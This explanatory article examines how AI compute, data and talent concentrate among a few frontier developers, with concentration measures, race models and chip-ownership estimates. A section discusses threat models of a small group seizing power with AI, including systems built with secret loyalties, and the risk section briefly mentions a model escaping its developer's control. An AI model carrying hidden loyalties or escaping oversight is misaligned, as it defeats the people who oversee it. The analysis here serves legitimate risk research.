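# Concentration of Compute, Data and Talent Among Few AI Developers, and the Effects of Their AGI Framing

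## What compute, data, talent and AGI-centred framing are

A handful of companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. In the United States the biggest are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory), Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI, formerly xAI. Building their models takes huge numbers of specialised chips, very large collections of text and other material, and people who know how to use both. Economists, regulators and AI researchers disagree about how much control a few firms have over these inputs, and whether that control makes an AI catastrophe more or less likely. Another dispute concerns the way several of these companies describe their work, as building artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. This framing may affect what investors fund, what governments fear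 and how far ordinary users follow a chatbot's advice.

### How developers make and run a frontier model

A *frontier developer* is a company that builds models at or near the highest level of capability of the time. A model is a computer program with a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that determine its output for each input. An algorithm sets these numbers during training. The program processes examples, and when its output is wrong, the algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly so that later outputs are closer to the correct ones.

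The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the science written for policymakers by more than 100 experts, divides AI development into six stages. First, developers and data workers collect raw material, much of it from the internet, remove duplicates and harmful content, and label some of it by hand. They then pre-train the model on billions or trillions of examples. This stage needs the most compute, taking weeks or months and tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. In post-training, staff train the model further on narrower material, or reward outputs that human judges prefer or answers that a computer can check, such as the solution to a maths problem. Post-training takes less compute than pre-training and a lot of labour. In the remaining stages, engineers add features such as a chat window, web search and filters, release the system, and update it as faults are found.

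*Compute* is the computing capacity used to develop, train and run models. Running a finished model for users is called *inference*. If someone asks for a holiday plan, for example, the model uses compute to produce one from patterns in geography, transport and food that it learned in training. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, need more compute per question. Developers therefore have to pay for compute to run models as well as to build them, and a developer with many users has to divide its chips between serving them and building the next model.

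Data supplies the patterns that a model learns. In this debate, "talent" usually means the researchers and engineers who choose the methods, rather than the people who label examples, though labelling also costs money. Researchers use a lot of compute because they find out what works by experiment. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, reports that most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to research and experiments rather than to final training runs. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, and a developer with chips still needs people who know which runs to start.

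The inputs can partly replace one another. Developers can save some human labour by generating *synthetic data* with a computer. They can also use *distillation*, which means training a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Distillation is cheap and helps weaker developers catch up, but it can't by itself advance the frontier because somebody must already have built the teacher. Users of an *open-weight model*, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, avoid the cost of training but still need chips for inference.

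### Who makes, owns and uses the chips

A company said to "have" compute may be in any of three positions. Chip makers such as Nvidia sell the processors. Data-centre owners buy, house and power them. Developers run models on them, using machines they own or rent. The largest data-centre owners, called *hyperscalers*, are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and, in some counts, Oracle. All except Meta rent capacity to other firms as cloud companies, as do smaller specialists such as CoreWeave. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the compute they use.

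Google occupies all three positions. It has its own TPU chips and data centres, runs Google DeepMind, and rents computing capacity to outside customers, including Anthropic, which competes with Google DeepMind.

Epoch AI counts the owners of compute separately from its users because the owner of a machine is not always its user. When OpenAI trains a model on machines it rents from Microsoft, Epoch AI lists Microsoft as the owner and OpenAI as the user. Google's total likewise includes more than Google DeepMind can use, since cloud customers and Google's other products take part of it. Ownership matters more when asking who could refuse capacity to a rival once a contract runs out, while use is the better guide to who can train the next large model this year.

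Some cases fit neither column well. Cloud companies also run OpenAI's models on their own machines for their own customers. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) treats it as debatable whether this is OpenAI's compute, because OpenAI gets part of the revenue but has no operational control. Ownership can also be unclear, because outside investors hold a stake in some data centres that people associate with a single technology company.

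Because chips differ in power, Epoch AI counts them in *H100-equivalents* (H100e), named after the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. It divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100e. The peak figures come from chip specifications, and actual performance can differ.

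### Measuring concentration

Suppose four firms own all the AI chips in an invented country, 100,000 of them, in shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent. The simplest measure of concentration is the *concentration ratio*, the combined share of the largest few holders. Here the top two hold 70 percent. (A real example is the 71 percent of the world's AI compute that the five largest hyperscalers owned at the end of 2025, by the estimate in Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*.)

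The ratio is easy to grasp and it throws a lot away. A country with shares of 60, 10, 10, 10 and 10 percent also has a top-two ratio of 70, yet one firm towers over the rest. The *Herfindahl-Hirschman index* (HHI) picks up the difference, because it squares every holder's percentage share before adding them up, so that large holders weigh more than in proportion to their size:

40² + 30² + 20² + 10² = 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000

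If one firm holds 60 percent and four hold 10 percent each, the sum is 4,000. A single owner would give the maximum of 10,000, and many tiny owners would give a figure near zero. American merger reviewers use the bands in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index*, which class a market as moderately concentrated between 1,000 and 1,800 points and highly concentrated above 1,800. In a highly concentrated market, they presume that a merger adding more than 100 points is likely to enhance market power. A merger adds twice the product of the two firms' shares, so if the two smallest firms in the invented country merged, the index would rise by 2 × 20 × 10 = 400.

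In a textbook model where firms sell identical products and compete by choosing how much to produce, their average profit margin, weighted by market share, equals the HHI (with shares written as fractions, so 0.30 here) divided by the price elasticity of demand, a measure of how strongly buyers react to price. With an elasticity of 2, the average margin would be 15 percent. Macheel (2024), in *An Explainer on How Market Concentration Is Measured*, warns that the link weakens when products differ or when fixed costs are high. The formula is a poor guide to AI prices because AI models differ and building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The official bands also need care, because regulators apply them to sales in a market, while a stock of chips is an input. A high index for chips means only that a few firms hold most of them.

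The more serious difficulty is deciding which total to use when calculating a share. Macheel gives the example of the iPhone, whose share depends on whether it competes with all mobile phones, all smartphones or only expensive ones. Chips pose the same problem, and the table counts the invented country's chips in four ways.

| Chips in the count | Shares (percent) | Top two (percent) | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|
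| All chips of the four firms, by owner | 40, 30, 20, 10 | 70 | 3,000 |
| The same, plus 100,000 older chips spread evenly over 100 small firms | 20, 15, 10, 5, then 100 firms with 0.5 each | 35 | 775 |
| Training chips only (all of the largest firm's, half of each other firm's) | 57, 21, 14, 7 | 79 | about 3,980 |
| All chips of the four firms, by user, where one developer rents everything that the second and third firms own | 50, 40, 10 | 90 | 4,200 |

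Chip ownership is the same in every row, yet the index ranges from below the "moderate" band to more than twice the "high" threshold. A percentage is therefore almost meaningless unless the report states what total it is based on. Real estimates involve similar choices, such as whether to count every chip sold or only those already running in a data centre, which may be weeks or months after the sale.

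### AGI and AGI-centred messages

The definition of AGI above, AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks, will do for most purposes, but specialists define it in different ways. A system could meet one of the following two standards and fail the other. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult" and measures it with the kinds of test that psychologists give to people. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, instead requires AGI to perform most economically valuable work at or above human level, which is close to the wording of OpenAI's charter.

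Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test the claim that existing systems already count as AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held under definitions based on task performance. It failed under definitions based on a full psychological profile, on how efficiently a system learns new skills, or on a ladder of capability levels. It could not be judged under economic definitions without data on whether machines had replaced workers. The exercise shows that verdicts can conflict, but it is a weak measure of how often they do, because one person chose and scored the definitions. Definitions also do not explain all of the disagreement over AGI, since, as Sarma and colleagues point out, people with the same definition and the same data still reach very different conclusions.

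A message is *AGI-centred* when it describes AI work, products or policy chiefly as steps toward AGI or superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). For example, a company releasing a new model could announce that the model checks invoices with fewer mistakes than the last one, or that it brings the world closer to a machine that does any job a person can. Only the second announcement is AGI-centred, though the product is the same. AGI-centred messages can be optimistic or pessimistic, so a warning that superintelligence may kill everyone counts as much as a promise that it will cure cancer. A passing mention of AGI in a technical paper does not make the paper AGI-centred.

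Essays by chief executives are the clearest examples of AGI-centred framing. Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, examines two from late 2024, *The Intelligence Age* by Sam Altman of OpenAI and *Machines of Loving Grace* by Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Both discuss the future of civilisation and announce no product or technical result. Barkett draws on the sociology of expectations, which studies how promises about a technology affect the present. Its central idea is that a promise can attract investment, staff and legitimacy, which make the promise more likely to come true. If evidence shows that this holds for AGI, then the framing helps move chips and researchers toward particular firms.

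### Expectation, trust and reliance

Late on a Sunday, a tenant wants to know how much notice her landlord must give her. She believes a prediction she read that AI will replace most lawyers within ten years. This is an *expectation*, a belief about what a technology will do and when. She doesn't trust the chatbot on her phone, which got a date wrong last week, but the advice office is shut, so she asks the chatbot anyway and copies its answer into an email. She has relied on a system she distrusts, and her high expectations of AI in general have not made her trust this one.

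*Trust* is the attitude that a system or a company will perform well or act in good faith. A person can trust one and not the other, so the tenant might think the company honest and its chatbot careless. *Reliance* is what a person does, such as following an answer or handing over a task. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews research on decisions that people make with AI advice, and it separates the two because someone like the tenant may have little trust in a system and still have to rely on it. Some researchers blur the distinction by treating the rate at which people accept an AI's suggestions as a measure of trust, which bidt's *The concept of trust in interdisciplinary research on human-AI interaction* criticises.

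Whether reliance is appropriate depends on whether the advice is correct. If the chatbot gave the wrong notice period, the tenant over-relied on it. If it was right and she had rejected its answer, she would have under-relied. *Appropriate reliance* means distinguishing correct advice from incorrect advice and acting accordingly. An experimenter can measure this by asking people for an answer, showing them the AI's advice and then asking again. The first answer is needed to distinguish people who were already right from those who copied the AI.

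### Kinds of evidence

The evidence on these matters is of very different kinds. Theory can show how concentration might lead to harm, but not how likely the harm is. Chip sales and electrical power give rough estimates of developers' computing capacity, with wide margins because developers rarely disclose exactly which chips they have. Employment and publication records show where researchers work but miss much of what they do there. A contract proves that a firm bought data, but not that the data improved a model. Case reports can follow one deal closely but can't establish what is typical. Market observation tracks prices, users and rival models but seldom isolates a cause. Text analysis establishes what companies wrote but, as Barkett concedes, not whether readers believed it. Testing belief requires surveys, which record what people report thinking at one date and under one wording,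 or experiments, which can show that a message changed people's answers, though usually after a brief exposure and in an artificial setting. Usage studies record real behaviour, such as a user copying an answer, but not whether the user trusted it.

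## Theory: why inputs concentrate and how that could be dangerous

Economists' standard explanation for industries with few sellers is that the product costs a lot to create but little to supply to each additional customer, so large sellers have lower costs per customer than small ones. In *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2024) applied this to *foundation models*, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots and coding tools. They saw a strong tendency toward concentration, even though many companies were competing fiercely to build these models at the time. Other forces work against concentration. *AI and the Economy* (2026) argues that a new technology can lower barriers to entry while also creating economies of scale, and that AI does both.

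### Training costs and the number of users

A developer pays once to pre-train a model, much less to adapt it to each area of use, and a small amount each time someone uses it. If the one-off costs are F, serving a user for a year costs c, and the model lasts a year, the average cost per user with n users is F/n + c.

A hypothetical developer spends $40 a year to serve each user. The table shows its average cost per user for a model that costs $2 billion to train and for one that costs $20 billion.

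| Users | Average cost, $2 billion model | Average cost, $20 billion model |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | $240 | $2,040 |
| 100 million | $60 | $240 |
| 500 million | $44 | $80 |
| 1 billion | $42 | $60 |

With the cheaper model, a developer has gained most of the cost advantage of size by the time it reaches 100 million users, and growing from 500 million to a billion saves only $2 per user. Whether large fixed costs lead to monopoly therefore depends on how large they are relative to the market.

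Suppose a billion people will each pay $100 a year for a model, and $60 of that remains for training after serving costs. A $2 billion model needs 33 million users to break even, so the market can support about 30 developers. A $20 billion model needs 333 million users, so the market can support only three. But if the more expensive model is good enough that people will pay $240, and serving still costs $40 per user, it breaks even at 100 million users and the market can support ten. Korinek and Vipra describe the same opposing effects of rising investment and a growing market, and they leave open which will rise faster.

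These calculations also assume that prices won't fall. Developers with near-identical models have reason to undercut each other, and Korinek and Vipra report that many observers in 2024 thought prices barely covered running costs. At a price of $44 a year, the developer of the $20 billion model would need five billion customers. So fierce competition may be a stage on the way to concentration, as it was for many digital platforms, where many entrants lost money for years until only one or a few survived. This makes the theory hard to test, because it can seem to fit a market with many firms as well as one with few.

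Imitation and falling costs weaken the advantage of size. Less than 20 months after the first GPT-4, OpenAI had cut the cost of generating a given amount of text by 92 percent while improving the model. A company that needs only last year's capability can often get it for a fraction of the original price, particularly if it distils a stronger model or starts from an open-weight one. High training costs therefore protect the newest models from competition far more than they protect slightly less advanced ones.

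### Scaling laws

Training costs keep rising because of *scaling laws*, regularities that predict how much a model improves when its developer uses more compute to train it. In the usual form, the model's error falls as a power of compute:

error = k × C^(−b)

Here C is training compute, and k and b are constants that researchers estimate from smaller runs. If b is 0.05, a round number chosen for illustration, the developer has to multiply compute by (1/0.9)^(1/0.05), or about 8.2, to cut the error by a tenth. A second cut of a tenth brings the total to about 68 times the original compute, and a third brings it to more than 550 times.

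Korinek and Vipra consider predictability as important as cost, because a company that can forecast what a larger training run will achieve faces less uncertainty when it invests. Developers have acted accordingly, increasing the compute in frontier models about 4.1-fold a year over the 15 years to 2024.

Under the same formula, with b at 0.05, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute has an error only 12 percent higher. If compute grows 4.1-fold a year, a developer with an eighth of the leader's compute is using as much as the leader used about 18 months earlier. Whether customers care about such a gap depends on the task. Someone planning a holiday may not notice it, but the second-best model may be nearly useless for finding a security flaw.

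Data may run short before compute does. Markus' Academy's *AI Scaling Laws and Market Structure* (2025), a summary of a talk by Korinek, mentions concerns about a "data wall" and lists ways around it: synthetic data, more efficient training algorithms, and using more compute outside the training stage. More efficient algorithms help any developer that learns of them, but generating synthetic data takes compute, so it mostly helps the companies that already have the chips.

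### Users, their data and their habits

When a user rejects an answer and rephrases the question, the developer learns something about what went wrong. Training on many such exchanges can improve the product. A better product draws more users, who supply more exchanges. The same kind of loop helped search engines and social networks dominate their markets.

Korinek and Vipra think network effects are weaker for foundation models. A ChatGPT user, unlike a member of a social network, gains little directly when somebody else joins, and user data is not the main source of improvement. They also cite the economist Joshua Gans, who showed that learning from data can even favour the laggard if returns diminish quickly enough, since the leader may learn very little from its billionth conversation while the laggard is still learning from its millionth.

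Habit may matter more. People stay with the service they know, and a flat monthly fee discourages them from paying for two. Both effects are weaker when customers use several suppliers. For example, a company whose software sends each task to whichever model does it most cheaply doesn't get used to one supplier, and its data goes to several developers. Korinek and Vipra suggest common standards for the interfaces between programs and models, which would make it easier to use several suppliers.

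### Researchers, chips and AI that helps to build AI

Suppose a researcher finds a way to get 1 percent more work out of every chip. A developer with 10,000 chips gains the equivalent of 100 more, while a developer with a million gains the equivalent of 10,000 more. If a chip rents for $10,000 a year (another invented figure), the idea is worth $1 million a year to the smaller developer and $100 million a year to the larger one, which can therefore offer a far higher salary and still gain.

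Pay is only part of what attracts researchers to leading laboratories. Korinek and Vipra observe that researchers want the compute to work on the newest models, that employers use access to it to recruit, and that people at leading laboratories benefit from working with each other. New companies often have to pay a premium to hire researchers away from these laboratories. Promises of AGI may also attract them.

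Researchers can also leave and take what they know with them. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. xAI, founded in March 2023, had a model in third place on a widely used leaderboard within 17 months, which Korinek and Vipra took as a sign that anyone willing to spend enough could enter. Published research spreads knowledge even faster, because any developer can run a published method on its own chips. Before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, most AI laboratories shared their findings about model designs quite freely. Competition then ended this sharing and so weakened one of the forces that had kept the market open.

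The most important mechanism may be what Korinek and Vipra call an *intelligence feedback loop*. A developer with better in-house models can use them to write code and run research, and so build the next model sooner. In late 2024 Google said that AI produced more than a quarter of its new code, and AI now writes most of the code at the leading developers. The loop widens a lead only if the models improve at least as fast as further progress gets harder. In the extreme case, which RAND calls *decisive economic advantage*, AI capability, its use in the economy and reinvestment reinforce each other until rivals can no longer catch up.

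### Predictions that observation could contradict

The four predictions in the table follow from these mechanisms.

| Mechanism | Prediction | What would contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed training costs | Fewer developers remain at the frontier when training costs grow faster than revenue | New companies keep reaching the frontier while costs outrun revenue |
| Scaling laws | The developers with the most training compute have the best models | Developers with a small fraction of the leader's compute repeatedly match its newest models without distilling them |
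| Feedback loops from users or from AI research | The leader's advantage, measured in months, grows | The gap stays constant or shrinks |
| Inputs that raise each other's value | Researchers move toward employers that have just gained compute | They move as often toward employers with little compute |

Korinek and Vipra's own evidence counts against the third prediction coming true quickly. Their first draft, from September 2023, described GPT-4 as well ahead of every other model. By November 2024, 16 laboratories had models that beat the original GPT-4. That number mostly reflects the falling cost of an old capability, since the best models had also improved. The small gap between the leaders is stronger evidence. In blind comparisons by users, the top model would beat the fourth-ranked one only about 58 percent of the time. This comparison covers a single point in time, before AI did much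 of the research.

Even if all four predictions hold, they establish concentration but not power. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the AI supply chain, reviews economists' warnings against inferring market power from concentration, because a firm can win a large market share by being efficient. The arguments about catastrophe also need further premises.

### How a small group could seize power

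In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar set out how a small group might use advanced AI to take control of a country. The part of the argument that concerns concentration needs roughly these premises:

1. AI systems become able to do the work for which a would-be ruler now needs soldiers, officials and engineers. (Empirical, about future systems.)
2. The need for such people's cooperation is one of the main obstacles to seizing power today. (Empirical, about history.)
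3. A few people control the most capable systems, and nobody else has anything comparable. (Empirical, and dependent on the economic predictions.)
4. These people can direct the systems to illegal ends before colleagues, auditors or the authorities stop them. (Empirical, about security and law.)
5. Somebody in that position tries. (Empirical, and very hard to measure in advance.)

That the result would be a catastrophe is a value judgement, though not one that many people dispute.

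If each of the five premises independently had an even chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be about 3 percent. But the premises aren't independent. A developer far ahead of its rivals would satisfy the third premise and make the fourth more likely, because outsiders would have no system good enough to detect what it was doing.

Davidson and colleagues distinguish three dangers: AI systems loyal to an institution's leader instead of its rules, secret loyalties built into a system, and exclusive access to powerful capabilities. Concentration among developers bears most directly on exclusive access and matters less for the other two. A president could equip an army with obedient machines from five competing suppliers. An employee could plant a secret loyalty in a small company's system, although rival developers' independent systems could be used to look for it.

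*AI centralization and the One Ring* argues that having several projects could remove much of the worry about a single dominant one. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* considers the reverse, merging Western efforts into one. The merger would leave no other Western project as a counterweight, reduce the rest of the world's access to advanced AI and tie the project closely to the US government. The essay calls the overall balance very unclear but tentatively opposes a merger because it would concentrate power. It also asks how much power would concentrate even with several projects. This matters because one of them could pull far ahead.

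The main counterargument is that a functioning state can monitor a few companies more easily than many, and has courts and police that the companies lack. This argument applies to a coup by a company. It is much weaker if the people seizing power run the government, and in that case they would also have only a few firms to take over.

### One failure everywhere

The second argument is about dependence. A single fault can stop hospitals, banks and power companies together if they rely on the same model or data centres, if the fault is present in every copy, and if they can't switch quickly to something else. All three conditions are empirical, and the second is likely to hold where the copies are identical.

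Concentration can make failures less frequent but more widespread. Suppose every model has a 1 percent chance each year of a serious hidden failure. If all institutions use one model, there is a 1 percent chance each year that they all fail together. If they divide evenly among ten models whose faults are independent, the chance that all ten fail in the same year is practically zero, but the chance that at least one fails rises to almost 10 percent. The average number of institutions that suffer a failure is the same in both cases.

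So the argument holds for harms that become catastrophic only when everything fails at once. It reverses for harms where one failure is enough, such as a model escaping its developer's control and doing damage well beyond its own users, because each additional developer adds another chance of such a failure.

It is also a strong assumption that developers fail independently. Ten developers that train on much of the same internet text, use the same chips and distil the same teacher model may share many flaws. A large developer can also afford more testing. If that cut its yearly chance of failure from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, it would offset some of the danger of shared dependence on one developer. A larger budget doesn't guarantee more testing per unit of risk, so whether large developers do more is an empirical question.

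### Outside scrutiny

Outsiders need access to a model, compute to test it and people who understand it in order to find its faults. According to the argument from scrutiny, a few companies hold all three and have commercial reasons to withhold what they know, and outsiders would have caught dangers that the companies missed or hid. Each of these claims is empirical. Korinek and Vipra give some support to the first, observing that expensive compute and competition for staff make staying at universities less attractive to researchers.

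The second step is a weaker argument against concentration, because concentration could either increase or reduce secrecy. AI laboratories stopped publishing freely when competition intensified, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) likewise argues that racing promotes secrecy and makes robust public debate about the risks harder. A monopolist would have fewer rivals to hide from, but it would also have no competitor able to check its claims.

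### Regulation, coordination and misuse

Some argue that having few developers has advantages, because a regulator with limited staff can inspect five companies more thoroughly than fifty, and five chief executives can reach an agreement more easily. This reduces the danger only if the five companies account for most of it and don't gain more influence over the regulator than it has over them. Both conditions are empirical, and the first depends on how far open-weight models lag behind. On the second, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) mentions critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect established firms and their profits.

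On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. These six companies cover a large part of the frontier. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), each promises internal controls on its models, a team to check that the controls work, an external auditor and an oversight committee of its board. The accord is voluntary, however, and has no penalties. It doesn't limit the speed of development or require the companies to publish their audit results. Having few parties made the accord easy to sign, but the argument depends on a stronger agreement.

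According to *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), developers worry that working together on safety could bring antitrust scrutiny, and Anthropic has asked regulators to say what the law permits. An agreement to slow development looks more like a cartel when the companies are fewer and larger.

Some people also favour concentration because they expect it to reduce misuse. They argue that strong models give attackers help they could not otherwise get, that wide access gives this help to more attackers, and that defenders with the same models can't fully make up for it. These are empirical claims, and they may hold in some fields but not others. In computer security, for example, defenders can use a model to patch their own software, while defence against biological weapons is slow. Korinek and Vipra value open models because they help competition, but accept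 that open release would no longer be feasible for models that pose severe safety risks.

But the misuse argument is about access, and access can be wide even when there are few developers. A single company can sell its model to a billion people, while twenty small ones can each restrict theirs to vetted customers. The risk depends on whether a developer can refuse a request or cut off a user, which it can no longer do once anyone can download the model. Concentration at the frontier also only delays misuse, because the cost of any given capability falls and attackers can eventually get last year's most advanced capabilities elsewhere.

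### How many rivals a race needs

A race could lead developers to neglect safety, and both sides of the debate cite this risk. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates the best-known simple model of such a race, which Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman published in 2016. Each firm has some capability and chooses how much safety to maintain, but more safety slows it down. The first to finish wins, and the winner's level of safety determines the chance of a disaster that destroys everyone's gains. Each firm can improve its odds of winning by cutting safety a little, which gives its rivals a reason to do the same.

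Gan's model adds the number of competitors. It covers a "takeoff period" from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory chooses what share of its compute to spend on making models more capable. Five percent goes to safety research and the rest to customers. Slower progress leaves more time for safety knowledge to accumulate, but a faster laboratory has a better chance of winning a commercial prize. A laboratory accepts another month of delay only if the month reduces the cumulative hazard by at least

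N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

where N is the number of laboratories, r the monthly discount rate, κ the strength with which a head start improves the odds of winning, and π the prize's share of the industry's final value. The first term grows with N because each laboratory counts only its own fraction of the shared danger. The second grows because there are more rivals to take the prize from (π shrinks as N rises, but not by enough to cancel this).

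| Laboratories | Compute spent on capability research (percent) | Takeoff period (months) | Probability of catastrophe (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three under a common rule | 0.06 | 69 | 6 |
| Two, racing | 11 | 27.7 | 53 |
| Three, racing | 50 | 18 | 75 |
| Four or five, racing | 95 | 14.6 | 81 |

With N = 1 the formula equals r, the same threshold as under the common rule. Going from one developer to two therefore increases the danger much more than going from three to five. If this is right, reducing ten frontier developers to three does not end the race, and reducing them to one would end it but create the danger described in the argument about seizing power.

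The percentages deserve little weight. Gan took the 75 percent for three laboratories from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set κ so that three laboratories would choose to spend half their compute on research. When Gan put the danger at full speed at 25 percent instead, a common rule lowered the probability by 21 points rather than 69. The baseline also assumes that an extra laboratory adds no hazard at a given research share. If each one does add hazard, laboratories may slow down as their number grows beyond three, but total risk still rose in every case Gan calculated, from one laboratory to five.

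Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar conclusion in a different way. They divide a fixed pool of resources among the firms and find that having more firms share it shifts spending from safety to speed. Beyond a critical number of firms, the firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. The Harris School of Public Policy (2026) quotes Dziuda as explaining that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win. In some settings of the model, it is better to have fewer firms with more resources each, so that they can invest in both speed and safety.

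Two rivals can also both hold back. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms watch each other's progress while safety knowledge advances at its own steady rate, and a disaster becomes possible once the leading firm's progress outpaces that knowledge. When the hazard is low, racing is the only equilibrium among those they study. At intermediate levels, both racing and mutual restraint are equilibria, and at high levels racing is no longer one. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) finds the same pattern in a two-player game where each side always plays safe or always plays unsafe. With its payoffs, unsafe play is the only equilibrium if the maximum risk is below about 52 percent, safe play is the only one above about 92 percent, and either can persist in between. In these models, the rivals' choices depend heavily on how dangerous they believe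 racing is, so much depends on evidence that they may interpret differently.

More players may not change the basic problem. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), another two-player model, was built with the United States and China in mind, and its main result reportedly holds with more players. This matters for proposals to merge American developers, since a merger would remove domestic rivals but leave the foreign one. *Should there be just one western AGI project?* raises, but does not settle, the possibility that competitors might instead try to outdo each other on safety. That would require customers or governments to notice and reward safety, and whether they would is again an empirical question.

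If the number of rivals can't safely fall to one, a race has to be slowed some other way. A promise by one company to slow down helps only partly. In Gan's model, when one of three laboratories slows to the pace a binding rule would set for all three, the others cut their research share only from 50 to 35 percent, and the industry gets 27 percent of the risk reduction that the rule would bring. Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their newest capabilities until release, because a firm that cheats can build a longer lead before the other side responds.

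Gan models the extreme case of visibility, in which every laboratory publishes its capability findings immediately. No laboratory can then get ahead, and they all slow to the pace set by the common rule without anyone enforcing it. In practice, companies publish late and keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish. The model also leaves out misuse, although immediate publication would give attackers the findings as soon as everyone else.

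## Estimates of who owns and who uses AI compute

No public register lists the world's AI chips. Nvidia names few of its buyers, cloud companies report capital spending without separating out AI chips, and OpenAI is the only frontier developer that has disclosed its capacity over several years. Epoch AI estimates the missing figures in two datasets, one on owners and one on users. By these estimates, the five largest hyperscalers owned most of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, while the five frontier developers with the most compute probably used less than half of the total.

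### How Epoch AI traces chips to their owners

Epoch AI starts with the revenue that chip makers report every quarter. It divides the revenue from each type of chip by the chip's estimated average price to get the number sold. Working out who bought the chips is harder. Epoch AI assigns Google's TPUs to Google, Amazon's Trainium chips to Amazon, and Huawei's Ascend chips to Chinese customers as a group. Nvidia makes most of the world's AI compute and has many customers, so Epoch AI combines several kinds of evidence to divide Nvidia's sales among them.

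Nvidia has said repeatedly that its four or five largest customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue. Financial analysts estimate how much of that half comes from each company. Bloomberg's analysts, for example, attributed 19 percent of Nvidia's total revenue to Microsoft. Data centres accounted for about 88 percent of total revenue, so if Microsoft bought only data-centre products, its share of data-centre revenue was about 22 percent (19/0.88).

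Epoch AI checked the analysts' figures against capital spending. The figures mostly date from 2024, when Meta's share was about 11 percent. If that share had stayed the same in 2025, Meta would have spent a smaller part of its capital budget on Nvidia's products than the year before, even though it was investing heavily in AI. Epoch AI thought this unlikely and raised its estimate for 2025 to about 13 percent.

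The largest buyers also pay 5 to 10 percent less than others, so their money buys more chips. If hyperscalers make up a share h of the market and get a discount d, the number of chips they receive is larger than their share of revenue suggests by a factor of

(1 − h × d) / (1 − d)

With h at 0.5 and d at 0.1, this is 0.95/0.9, or about 5.6 percent more chips.

Epoch AI's estimates for xAI and CoreWeave involve less guesswork. It bases its xAI figure on estimates of the company's data centre capacity, and its CoreWeave figure on the company's own filings, which reported 250,000 chips and 360 megawatts of power at the end of 2024. At typical rental prices, CoreWeave's estimated chips would have earned about $4.9 billion in 2025, close to its actual revenue of $5.1 billion. This supports the CoreWeave estimate but doesn't test the much larger figures for the hyperscalers, which publish no such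 chip counts.

Epoch AI then converts everything to H100e and repeats the calculation many times, each time drawing the uncertain inputs from plausible ranges. Its headline figure is the median result, and its interval covers the middle 90 percent of results. The interval is no more reliable than the ranges Epoch AI chose, some of which are guesses.

### Who owned the chips

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 63 percent of the world's AI compute in the first quarter of 2024 and 71 percent in the last quarter of 2025. Another Epoch AI summary of the same dataset gives about 60 percent and two-thirds. The shares are uncertain by several percentage points, but both sets of figures show ownership becoming more concentrated.

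Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google held about 5 million H100 equivalents (H100e), a quarter of the total. Google's own TPUs provided almost 4 million of these, whereas the other hyperscalers got most of their compute from Nvidia. Meta had about 2.3 million H100e, CoreWeave about 850,000 and xAI about 550,000.

These figures roughly bound the HHI for ownership. Google's 25 percent and Meta's 11.5 percent contribute about 760 points. The hyperscalers own 71 percent in total, which leaves 34.5 percent for Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle. None of these three holds more than Google, so together they contribute between about 400 and 715 points. If no other owner is larger than CoreWeave, the rest of the world adds at most 125 points, which puts the index between about 1,150 and 1,600, in the "moderately concentrated" band. The owners' power over the developers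 that rent from them also depends on their contracts.

### From electricity to chips

OpenAI discloses its computing capacity in terms of electrical power. By its own figures, it finished 2023 with 0.2 gigawatts (GW), 2024 with 0.6 GW and 2025 with 1.9 GW. Epoch AI notes that 1.9 GW would supply roughly 1.5 million average American homes.

Converting power into compute depends on which chips used the power. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) allows about 1,450 watts for each H100, including its share of the server and other computing equipment, and about 2,090 watts for a GB200, a newer Nvidia chip with 2.5 times the H100's peak speed. A megawatt can therefore run about 690 H100e using H100s or 1,210 H100e using GB200s. At 1.9 GW, OpenAI would have had 1.3 million H100e if it used only H100s, or 2.3 million if it used only GB200s.

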